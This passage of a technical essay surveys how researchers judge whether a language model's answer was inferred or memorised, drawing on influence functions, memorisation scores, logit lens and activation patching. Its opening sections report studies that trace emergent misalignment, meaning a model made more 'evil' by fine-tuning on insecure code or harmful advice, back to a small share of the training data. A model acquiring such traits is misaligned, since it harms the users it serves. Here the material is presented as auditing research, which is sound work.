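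Concept Influence starts from a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If a is the activation vector for a test question, the product v·a measures how strongly the trait is present. The method replaces the query gradient in the usual formula with the gradient of v·a. For the revenge answer, it picked out documents about criminality and conspiracy theories.

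Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make the model substantially more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, the evil score was near 1 per cent with the full mixture and about ten times higher with the selected examples. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. However, the selection also removes most of the harmless half, so part of the increase may come from diluting the harmful examples less.

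The choice of query can also change how concentrated the influence looks. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the slanted opinions by topic, the most influential fifth of the groups contained 70 per cent of the examples under Concept Influence and about 50 per cent under ordinary influence functions. They interpret this as influence being concentrated in fewer groups. But the percentages are shares of the examples, not of the influence, so the difference may partly reflect a tendency to rank large groups higher.

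Format is another possible reason for high scores. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in three datasets without changing their content and found that format alone can strongly affect how much misalignment the training causes. An example may therefore be influential because it looks like a request for advice, regardless of what advice it contains.

The examples that matter most also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6 for most pairs of models on advice about cars, but some correlations were negative for careers and education. Different runs of the same model had higher correlations, from 0.75 to 0.85.

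### One vector for many documents

*Connecting the Dots* argues that a model that names City 50337 more likely learned the city's identity during fine-tuning than recalled the distances and worked out the location when asked. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the same task when given up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a model could store such an identity. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They recorded what an add-on in one layer contributed at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions lay almost exactly along a single line. In effect, the training had added one constant vector to the activations.

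The researchers also trained a vector directly, without the matrices. For the city task, they added it only where the codename appeared, and the model could then identify the city and answer questions about it. They hypothesize that the vector moves the codename's representation towards the model's existing representation of the real city.

This would explain why the credit is diffuse. Let u be the added vector, starting at zero, and let gᵢ be the gradient of document i's loss with respect to u. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, each document moves u by −ηgᵢ. If q is the gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" with respect to u, that log-probability rises by approximately

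$$q^\top u = -\eta\sum_i q^\top g_i$$

Each document supplies one term of the sum, and thousands of terms may be similar in size. Training adds them into a vector that already stores the conclusion "Paris", so the model only has to use that vector when somebody asks for the city's name. Training on thousands of paraphrases of "City 50337 is Paris" could produce a similar vector and an equally diffuse attribution profile.

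This is less certain for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In Gemma, add-ons in all layers failed almost completely on the city test, and only those in a single middle layer had some success. Wang and colleagues tried to train a model to report a hidden trigger for risky behaviour, but LoRA and the vector both failed, so the test couldn't show whether some tasks need a more complicated mechanism.

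### True and false associations

A model can also reach an unjustified conclusion in the same way that it reaches a correct one. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The model concludes that Raul speaks French. If the training data instead states that Alice codes in Java, the model concludes that Raul does too.

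The researchers tested this on five models, using facts about invented people. Each dataset paired five facts with five implications, but gave the implication for only a fifth of the people. For everyone else, the researchers ranked the ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them. In the table, 0 means that the expected answer always came first. Ranking the answers at random would average 4.5, and putting the five answers of the right type first, in random order, would average 2.

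| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The models learned real associations best, probably because these agreed with what they already knew. But all five models also learned to predict music from sport, an arbitrary pairing. As few as four people per pairing were enough. Heidari and colleagues fitted their datamodels to this music-from-sport task, so the effects they measured there are for an arbitrary association.

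Huang and colleagues trace both results to a bias in gradient descent. They studied a one-layer network that multiplies two trained matrices to connect people with answers. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training favours those whose product has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A simplified example shows the effect. Let the columns stand for Alice and Raul, the rows for "Paris" and "French", and x for the unknown link between Raul and French:

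$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}$$

For x up to 1, the square of the nuclear norm is 4 + (1−x)², which is smallest at x = 1, so the bias fills in the missing link. If the network instead trains the product as a single matrix, gradient descent favours a small Frobenius norm. The square of that norm is the sum of the squared entries, here 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's language. In the experiments, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the two-matrix version predicted the missing implications.

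Replacing "French" with "Java" changes nothing in this calculation, so the attribution profile should look the same. The statement that Raul lives in Paris is indispensable, but the statements about other Parisians can largely replace one another. If there are hundreds of them, much of the credit may be spread thinly across them, whether or not the conclusion is true.

Calling the Java answer a hallucination may be a little harsh. Everyone in Paris whose programming language appears in the training data uses Java, so a person with no other information might make the same guess. The model erred by treating a coincidence in a small sample as a rule.

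### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can check whether deleting the highest-scoring documents would remove an answer by retraining the model without them. For emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that deleting even a fifth of the bad examples would help little. A developer would have to remove nearly all of them or add enough good ones to counteract them.

The auditor still doesn't know whether the documents state the conclusion or only contain evidence for it. Reading a sample will often show which, and training on very few of them may too. One clear statement, repeated enough times, could teach the model that City 50337 is Paris, but the city's distance from one other city could not, however often it was repeated.

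Another test is to change the documents together. If an experimenter replaces all the distances for City 50337 with those for Lagos, a model that relies on them should answer "Lagos". Similarly, if the experimenter changes every "Java" to "Python", the model should conclude that Raul codes in Python. The test shows that the documents determine the answer, but checking whether the answer is justified requires comparing it with evidence from outside the training data.

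## Can a memorisation score also measure inference?

Privacy and copyright researchers score how strongly a language model has memorised a text. Their scores are high when training on the text makes the model much better at predicting it. An auditor might want to treat an answer with a low score as one that the model inferred.

### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training text x as

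$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is a model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy at predicting each token of x from the tokens before it. The score is the average accuracy of models trained on x minus the average accuracy of models not trained on x.

The researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. For any given document, about 100 models had trained on it and about 300 had not, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document.

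For the Lima example, suppose we measure accuracy only on the last word of each sentence. A model that trained on "Bo was born in Lima" completes it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a model that didn't train on it does so 5 per cent of the time. The sentence's memorisation score is the difference, 0.90. If the same holds for "Ana's closest friend is Bo", both premises are strongly memorised.

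Suppose one more document contains the sentence "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima", which a model trained on both premises can infer 90 per cent of the time. If the comparison models train on everything except this document, they have both premises, and the conclusion scores only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. But if each model trains on a random quarter of the data, only one in sixteen has both premises. The average accuracy without the document is then 0.90/16 + 0.05 × 15/16, or about 0.10, and the conclusion scores 0.85. It looks memorised, even though the full model could easily have inferred it, because most of the comparison models never had both premises.

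If no training text states the conclusion, it has no score at all, because there are no models that trained on it. Zhang and colleagues offer a related measure, counterfactual influence, for the effect of training on one text x on the accuracy for a different text x′:

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x')] - \mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[M(A(S),x')]$$

A text's memorisation score is its influence on itself. To study an inferred answer, we need to measure each premise's influence on "Lima" in the combined question. In the example, that influence is 0.85 if the models train on all the other documents, but 0.21 if they train on random quarters of the documents, which usually lack the other premise.

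Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of texts with high influence were mostly copies. The strongest pair in their examples, with an influence of 0.38, was the same news report at two web addresses. Two differently worded reports of a turkey recall had an influence of only 0.04, and the researchers saw no relationship between texts with an influence below 0.02. They suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no wording, the kind of influence that inference from premises would require.

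### Learning from the rest of the data

A model can get better at predicting a text it hasn't trained on by learning from other texts. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having seen the whole sequence. In another of their examples, a German speaker learning a German paragraph by heart has less to memorise than an English speaker, because knowing the language makes much of the paragraph predictable.

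Their measure, contextual memorisation, therefore compares the model with the best it could have done without the text. The loss on a left-out text usually falls while the model learns general patterns, then rises again as the model overfits the texts it does train on. If L(e) is the loss after e passes over the data when the text is included, and L* is the lowest loss the text ever reaches when it is left out, the score is

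$$\text{mem}_{\text{ctx}}(e) = \frac{L^{*} - L(e)}{L^{*}}$$

or zero if L(e) is above L*. In their version of the counterfactual score, the left-out loss after the same number of passes takes the place of L*.

Suppose the left-out loss is 1.5 after three passes, falls to its minimum of 1.0, and rises to 1.6 after twenty. With the text included, the loss is 1.2 after three passes and 0.4 after twenty. Between those two points, the counterfactual score rises from 0.20 to 0.75 and the contextual score from 0 to 0.60. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because L* is the lowest value the left-out loss reaches.

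This correction matters for inference because a network's ability to combine facts can appear during training and then fade, as it did in Zhang and Chen's looped networks. If a left-out conclusion was easy to infer when this ability peaked, the contextual score reflects that, whereas a counterfactual score calculated at the end of training would class the conclusion as one the model could only have memorised.

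Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on strings from artificial grammars, which let them control how often each string occurred. A common definition counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold. By that definition, in one experiment, Mistral-7B memorised the most frequent of three strings after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar rules with other strings, so the model can predict it fairly well without having trained on it. Larger training sets also lowered both the counterfactual and contextual scores while raising the number of strings below the fixed threshold.

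A low contextual score therefore means the rest of the data would have been almost enough. For "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima", that data might contain the two premises, but it might also contain a paraphrase of the conclusion.

### Answers that are common anyway

Both measures normally require retraining. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose one that needs only the finished model. They point out that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder, even if the exact sentence was in its training data. Their metric counts a continuation s of a prompt p as memorised only if P(s | p) is high and the ratio

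$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

is also high. They estimate P(s) by giving the model thousands of random passages from its training data and averaging the probability of s after each one.

To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and calculated counterfactual scores for 50 pairs of prompt and continuation, retraining separately for each pair. The two measures correlated at 0.71. They then applied the metric to the larger Llama and OPT models. Of the sequences that a test based on P(s | p) alone would classify as memorised, 55 to 90 per cent were statistically common. Even among sequences known to occur only once in the training data, the figure was around 40 per cent. These percentages depend on the cut-off for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set the cut-off for each model using easily predicted phrases, and it doesn't guarantee any particular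 error rate.

The metric can filter out some guesses, but it can't distinguish inference from recall, because an inferred answer depends on its question as much as a memorised one does. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90 after the question about Ana's friend and 0.0001 after random text, the ratio is 9,000 whether the model combined two premises or remembered a sentence.

Random text is also a weak baseline for questions of a known type. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.04 after every question about a birthplace and 0.0002 after random text, the ratio is 200, even though the model is only guessing. An auditor could instead compare the question with others of the same form about different people, which would bring the ratio down to 1.

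### What a low score leaves open

Most texts have low counterfactual scores, including texts the model has trained on many times. Zhang and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the articles in a news collection never scored above 0.2, even after 60 passes over the data. Articles generated from a template, such as notices about new stock options, scored about 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 articles that had at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even models trained on them couldn't predict them.

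Repetition is the main problem with treating a low score as a sign of inference. If fifty pages give the birthplace of Ana's closest friend in different words, each page scores close to zero even though the model has memorised the answer. The table compares this case with the others, using similar questions as the baseline for the prior-aware ratio.

| How the model reaches the answer | Effect of removing one statement of it | Effect of removing all statements of it | Prior-aware ratio |
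|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls it from a single text | Large | Large | High |
| Recalls it from fifty paraphrases | None | Large | High |
| Guesses the most common answer | None | None | About 1 |
| Infers it from two premises | None | None | High |

Removing one statement of an answer from the training data and calculating the ratio gives the same result whether the model infers the answer or the data repeats it fifty times. Distinguishing the two cases requires removing every statement of the answer.

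Training on random quarters of the data sometimes leaves out enough copies to reveal a difference, but the result depends on how many copies there were. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, with ten copies of each premise, each copy has an influence of 0.07 on the answer. If the conclusion is stated twenty times, each statement has an influence of only 0.004. If it is stated ten times, each has an influence of 0.075, almost the same as a copy of a premise.

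### Memorisation inside written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, one score for the whole answer can hide a mixture of recall and inference. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) score each token separately with a method called STIM. For each position, they take the model's 20 most probable next tokens and compute the rank correlation between the tokens' probabilities and how often they occurred in a similar context in the pretraining data.

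They calculate it for three kinds of context. The local score uses the words immediately before the token, the mid-range score uses important words in the answer so far, and the long-range score uses the most important words in the question. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruit and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03, which suggests that the model was continuing a familiar phrase rather than reporting a count.

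Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on maths word problems, arithmetic formulas, counting and the capitalisation of book titles. The local score was the highest of the three scores for up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens. In a faulty step, the token with the highest overall score was wrong 31 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a random token.

The results are also evidence against treating a low memorisation score as a sign of inference. Memorisation scores were higher for maths problems and formulas, which need several dependent steps, than for counting and capitalisation. On ordinary inputs, where familiar patterns suited the problem, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. The reverse was true for unusual inputs, such as numbers written in base 2, because the familiar patterns misled the model.

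This is less surprising given that a chain of reasoning contains recalled facts. To write "Ana's closest friend is Bo, and Bo was born in Lima", a model has to recall two facts, and "Lima" may well be the city that occurs most often near "Bo" in the training data. The token would then rightly get a high memorisation score. A model can't combine facts it doesn't have, so inferring from memory requires strong memorisation of the premises, and finding it is not evidence against inference.

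### Changing the question

Another kind of score comes from changing the question slightly and checking whether the answer changes with it. A model that has memorised a solution may repeat it even when it no longer fits the question.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, applied this to school maths problems in 11 languages. They used three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and selected problems that each model had solved in at least one of ten attempts without written reasoning. They then either changed one number, which made the old answer wrong, or paraphrased the problem, which kept the answer the same.

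| 32-billion-parameter model, English | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% |
| Gave the right answer after a paraphrase | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some solutions but largely recompute them. The first row probably overstates memorisation, because about 10 per cent of the edits turned out not to change the answer.

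But a model that stops giving the old answer hasn't necessarily worked out the new one. The first row counts only matches with the old answer, so a model that guessed at random after every edit would score very well. A correct answer to the edited problem is better evidence of inference, but only for that problem. The model might still have recalled the answer to the original.

An experimenter could ask the question about Ana again for other people whose friends and birthplaces the model knows equally well. If the model answers correctly for Ana but fails for nearly everyone else, it probably memorised Ana's answer or took a shortcut. It may still have inferred the answer, though, because some networks can use only particular facts as the second step of an inference.

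### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference between recall and reasoning in the model's activations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model starts to answer, and subtracted the average for questions that mainly need recall from the average for questions that mainly need reasoning. This gives a direction in activation space, and a new question's position along it is a graded score.

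The score's rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needs was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle. The same direction separated the two groups across several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

Hong and colleagues also changed the activations while the models answered. Pushing them towards the reasoning side raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning part of a general knowledge test from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent, but only from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Pushing them the other way reduced accuracy more on versions of the GSM8K problems with different numbers than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the originals in training and could rely on memory.

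This is good evidence that the direction affects how the models perform. It is weaker evidence that an auditor can use the direction to determine how a model reached a particular answer, because the labels describe types of question. A model may recall the answer to a maths problem that appeared in its training data, and it may infer where Ana's closest friend was born even though the question looks like a request for a fact.

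The direction may even reflect the topic. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75 per cent accuracy, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96 per cent.

Two studies from 2026 disagree on whether the direction survives further training. Nabi compared the model with a public version further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across layers, or about 63 degrees. A direction recalculated for the new version still separated the two groups almost perfectly.

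Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found far less movement in models they trained themselves. The direction turned by 5.75 degrees in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4.86 degrees in a 4-billion-parameter one. The original direction still worked, with its accuracy in the smaller model falling from 92.6 to 92.4 per cent. Xia and colleagues did test this stability, although Nabi describes it as something they assumed without testing it directly.

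Both results may be right. Xia and colleagues measured the final layer during one training run with a low learning rate, while Nabi measured all 28 layers of a different model and had no control over how the public version was trained. Nabi also didn't report how well the old direction classified questions in the new version, and a direction that has turned by 63 degrees might still separate two groups that are far apart. An auditor would be wise to recalculate the direction for every version of a model.

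Xia and colleagues used the direction to reward varied solutions on the reasoning side. With their method, 60.0 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard competition problems were reasoning-aligned, compared with 45.8 per cent for the best rival method. This is hardly independent evidence of more reasoning, since the same direction served as both the target and the measure. The rise in their model's accuracy on altered school maths problems, from 80 to 93 per cent, is more convincing.

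It is also unclear how these measures relate to the counterfactual ones, which test the effect of removing training data. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failure on altered questions, and note that nobody knows whether the two kinds of memorisation involve the same mechanism.

### Combining scores for the premises and the conclusion

Memorisation scores for a conclusion and its premises are more useful together. Suppose an experimenter removes every known statement that Ana's closest friend was born in Lima, retrains the model, and finds that it answers "Lima" as often as before. Suppose also that both premises, who Ana's closest friend is and where that person was born, have high counterfactual scores. Then the model didn't depend on the known statements of the conclusion, and it had the facts it needed to infer the answer.

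The model may not have used the single facts to answer "Lima", though. It might have guessed, taken a shortcut, or learned the answer from a paraphrase that the experimenter missed. The small models that Karmim and colleagues trained could recall nearly all the single facts but still failed to combine them.

Measuring how each premise influences the answer to the combined question narrows the possible explanations further. If removing either premise makes the model stop answering "Lima", a missed paraphrase is unlikely to explain the answer, because the model could still have recalled "Lima" from it. The experimenter needs a control question here too, such as one about Carl's closest friend, who has no connection with Bo. If "Bo was born in Lima" has the same effect on that question, its influence is weak evidence of inference.

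When a premise appears in many documents, no single document will have a high counterfactual score. Thousands of pages give Marie Curie's birthplace, for example. The experimenter can ask the model where Curie was born to find out whether it knows, but has to remove all of those pages to measure their influence on another answer.

Even if both premises prove necessary, the model may have combined them during training and stored the conclusion, rather than combining them when asked. Removing a premise before training would prevent both, so it can't show which one happened. To find out, an experimenter has to change the model's internal representation of Bo while it answers.

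## Does the model work out the intermediate fact, and does the answer depend on it?

If a model works out "Lima" by first identifying Bo, changing its representation of Bo should change the answer. Philosophers of language proposed a similar test for people in the 1980s. One of them, Gareth Evans, imagined a small language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence's meaning separately, while another learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both would understand the same hundred sentences, so their answers alone couldn't show which speaker had learned the rule.

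*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about this debate, describes Evans and Martin Davies's solution. The speakers differ in what happens when they learn, forget or revise something. If the speaker who learned individual words forgets one name, ten sentences stop making sense at once, whereas the other speaker can forget one sentence and keep the rest. Evans applied this test to rules of language, which he didn't regard as beliefs, but it also works for ordinary premises. Somebody derives many conclusions from one belief if gaining, losing or revising that belief changes all of them together.

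Davies added revision to the test because people can lose several things together for unrelated reasons. He imagined a speaker who stores the hundred meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need nutrients. If one row loses its supply, the speaker forgets the meanings of ten sentences that share a name, even though the speaker never derived them from the meaning of that name. A lack of nutrients can erase meanings but can't replace them with the right new ones, so joint revision is better evidence than joint loss. According to the blog post, this may not settle the matter, because someone might invent a similar story for revision.

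Davies's problem arises in real language models. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that matter most for particular kinds of fact, such as nationalities or capitals. Switching off 1 per cent of neurons chosen this way cut accuracy on the matching kind of fact by more than 90 per cent in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, while switching off a random 1 per cent cut it by less than 10 per cent. The models lost facts about different people's nationalities together, even though one person's nationality doesn't follow from another's.

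Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. The main requirement is that a single internal cause produces all the answers that express the same fact. Changing that cause should then change all those answers and no others. If a network has instead memorised each question-answer pair separately, changing one pair should affect only that pair.

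Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment that edited a small part of GPT-J's weights so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model then gave the new location in response to differently worded prompts, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The tests mostly used paraphrases, which can show that a model stores a fact in one place but not that it derives other facts from it. One example goes beyond paraphrasing. After an edit that put the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people walking there pass the Brandenburg Gate.

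To test for inference, an experimenter needs several questions that depend on the edited fact in different ways. Suppose Bo works in Cairo and is Ana's closest friend and Carl's brother, and the experimenter changes Bo's birthplace from Lima to Quito.

| Question after the edit | If the model derives its answers | If it stored the conclusions | If the edit tied "Quito" to everything about Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
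| Where was Bo born? | Quito | Quito | Quito |
| Where was Ana's closest friend born? | Quito | Lima | Quito |
| Where was Carl's brother born? | Quito | Lima | Quito |
| Where does Bo work? | Cairo | Cairo | Quito |

The difference between these columns appears only across several answers, before and after a change, so no single attribution profile can record it.

### Reading the intermediate step

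Researchers can also look for the bridge entity inside the model while it answers. At its last layer, a language model converts its activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer. If "Bo" gets one of the highest scores while the model processes the question about Ana's friend, the model has probably identified the friend.

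In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used the logit lens to give each answer a graded score. They tested Llama 3 3B on 18 kinds of two-step task, such as translating the opposite of a word into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and then a new word or title. They analysed only cases in which the model got each step and the combination right, which left enough examples for only 12 of the 18 kinds.

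The score is 1 divided by the intermediate result's best rank in any layer. A best rank of first scores 1, and a best rank of tenth scores 0.1. In 82 per cent of the examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either clearly visible or almost absent. The opposite of a word nearly always appeared before its Spanish translation, but a film's director almost never appeared before the director's birth year.

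Tasks with higher scores were not much more likely to have high accuracy. Across tasks, the average score accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22), and in four other models the figure ranged from 8 to 45 per cent. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks, and they don't show whether the score predicts accuracy on individual questions within a task.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model skips the intermediate step when it has a simple direct route to the answer. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, both when it reads the word and when it predicts it. For some tasks, adding the same list of numbers to every input's representation gives a good approximation of the right answer's representation. The better this worked for a task, the less visible the intermediate result tended to be (r² = 0.65). For films, a direct route might partly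 rely on the film's period, which narrows down when its director could have been born, though this is speculation.

A low score doesn't prove that the model skipped the director, because the logit lens detects only information in the format that the model uses for its output. The score is also based on only the first token of a name, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a patchscope, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model complete it. They found broadly similar patterns, but the correlation with the simple direct route was weaker (r² = 0.30).

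Different methods can also give different results for the same activations. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped networks. After the early passes, a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each stage, recovered more about the stored facts than the ordinary output step did. An experimenter who used only the ordinary step would have concluded that the facts became available later than they did.

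Conversely, a network may not use everything an experimenter can decode from it. Khandelwal and Pavlick often found the intermediate result even when the final answer was wrong. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained identified the bridge entity even in questions whose second fact it couldn't use. Massoli and colleagues could still decode traces of earlier entities from one looped network after it had moved on to later ones.

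### Replacing the intermediate step

An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity by replacing that entity inside the network and leaving the question unchanged. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they studied how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

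The researchers first built a replacement model that approximates the original but is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how active features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. They then tested this path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

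The result is strong evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital. Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut alongside this two-step reasoning, so some of the support for "Austin" doesn't depend on the model identifying Texas. This is plausible, since Dallas and Austin must appear together in many texts.

The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate some more strongly when the replacement wasn't a US state. Strong enough activation could make the two-step route override a shortcut that had contributed much of the original answer. The method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that latent two-step reasoning happens, but not how often.

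A swap can also change the answer without showing that the answer depends on the intermediate fact. Suppose an experimenter copies an activation from the question "Where was Carl's closest friend born?" into the question about Ana. The activation may contain the birthplace of Carl's friend as well as the friend's identity, in which case the experimenter has inserted the new answer directly.

Khandelwal and Pavlick reduced this risk by copying an activation from a question with a different second step. For example, if a model is asked to translate the opposite of "philosophical" into German, the intermediate word is "practical" and the answer is "praktisch". They would copy the activation where "practical" was most visible into a run that translates the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. If the model uses the intermediate word, the Spanish word for "practical" should become more likely, although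 neither run would normally produce it.

On average, the score for that kind of answer rose by 0.20, while the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 and the score for the German answer rose by 0.24. The opposite therefore had some effect of its own, but the swap suppressed the original answer much more than it promoted the expected one. In an arithmetic task, the swap mainly made the other question's finished answer more likely, which is the problem the design was meant to expose. The effects were generally larger when the intermediate result had been clearly visible, which gives the graded score some support.

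The new answer also has to be correct for the replacement fact. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes swaps in models that answer questions about images. With a picture of the Canadian flag, replacing the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Another swap, from Denmark to Jamaica, changed an airport code from CPH to SIN, but the code for Jamaica's capital is KIN. Counting every changed answer as a success would have missed this error. Replacing the capital as well as the country gave better control.

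Massoli and colleagues ran a more precise test on a small looped network that answers questions by chaining facts stored in its weights, sometimes ten or more. At a single position, they replaced only the part of the activation that identified the current entity. Later entities in the chain changed to match, and so did the final answer. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity through a different relation and had the same steps remaining, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. The later steps therefore depended on the entity and hardly at all on how the network had reached it.

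Zhang and colleagues used a similar test during training. Early on, replacing the network's representation of a bridge entity with its representation of the same entity from another context usually made the answer wrong, because the two representations differed. As the network learned to answer new combinations, the answer more often stayed correct after the replacement. This fits the Evans–Davies account well, since one shared representation can support many conclusions. But both networks learned artificial facts, and a large language model may not separate its entities so neatly.

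### Do the steps happen in order?

Many accounts of latent reasoning assume the network finds the bridge entity in a lower layer and the answer in a higher one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this assumption with questions that combine up to four facts. They analysed questions for which the model got the final answer and all the single facts right, and used a patchscope to find the first layer where each entity became readable. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the subject of the question, with the answer, read at the question's last token.

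| Model | Hops | Average first layer for the first bridge entity | Average first layer for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

For four-hop questions in Llama, the answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Information only moves upwards through the layers, so the earliest trace of an answer in layer 4 can't have come from an entity that the network first identified in layer 5. In GPT-J, the averages were in the expected order, although the model answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

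Liu and colleagues propose that the words of a question make some answers more likely before the network has worked through the steps. This early signal may reflect guessing, because the questions draw on facts about continents, languages and nationalities, and a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers.

The final answer also may not depend on an early trace. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the lower layers at the end of the question, this affected GPT-J more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama, where the answer appeared unusually early, it had a much smaller effect than disturbing the subject. Llama showed the clearest reversal, yet it seemed to depend less on the early signal.

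The order may also vary between networks. Massoli and colleagues found that, for questions with six and twelve hops, the entities in their looped networks became readable in the order of the chain. An experimenter who looks for the bridge entity only in layers below the one where the answer first appears could find it in one model and miss it in another.

### Editing a premise

Another approach is to change a premise in the model's weights. Developers want to correct outdated facts without retraining the model, and they need the conclusions that depend on those facts to change too. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an edit changes an athlete's sport from basketball to football. In the example, basketball comes from the United States and football from Italy, so the edited model should name Italy as the country where the athlete's sport originated.

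MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark with more than 3,000 such cases, showed that existing editing methods often failed this test. Models could repeat an edited fact but didn't use it in longer chains. This may be because the models had memorised the conclusions rather than derived them from the facts.

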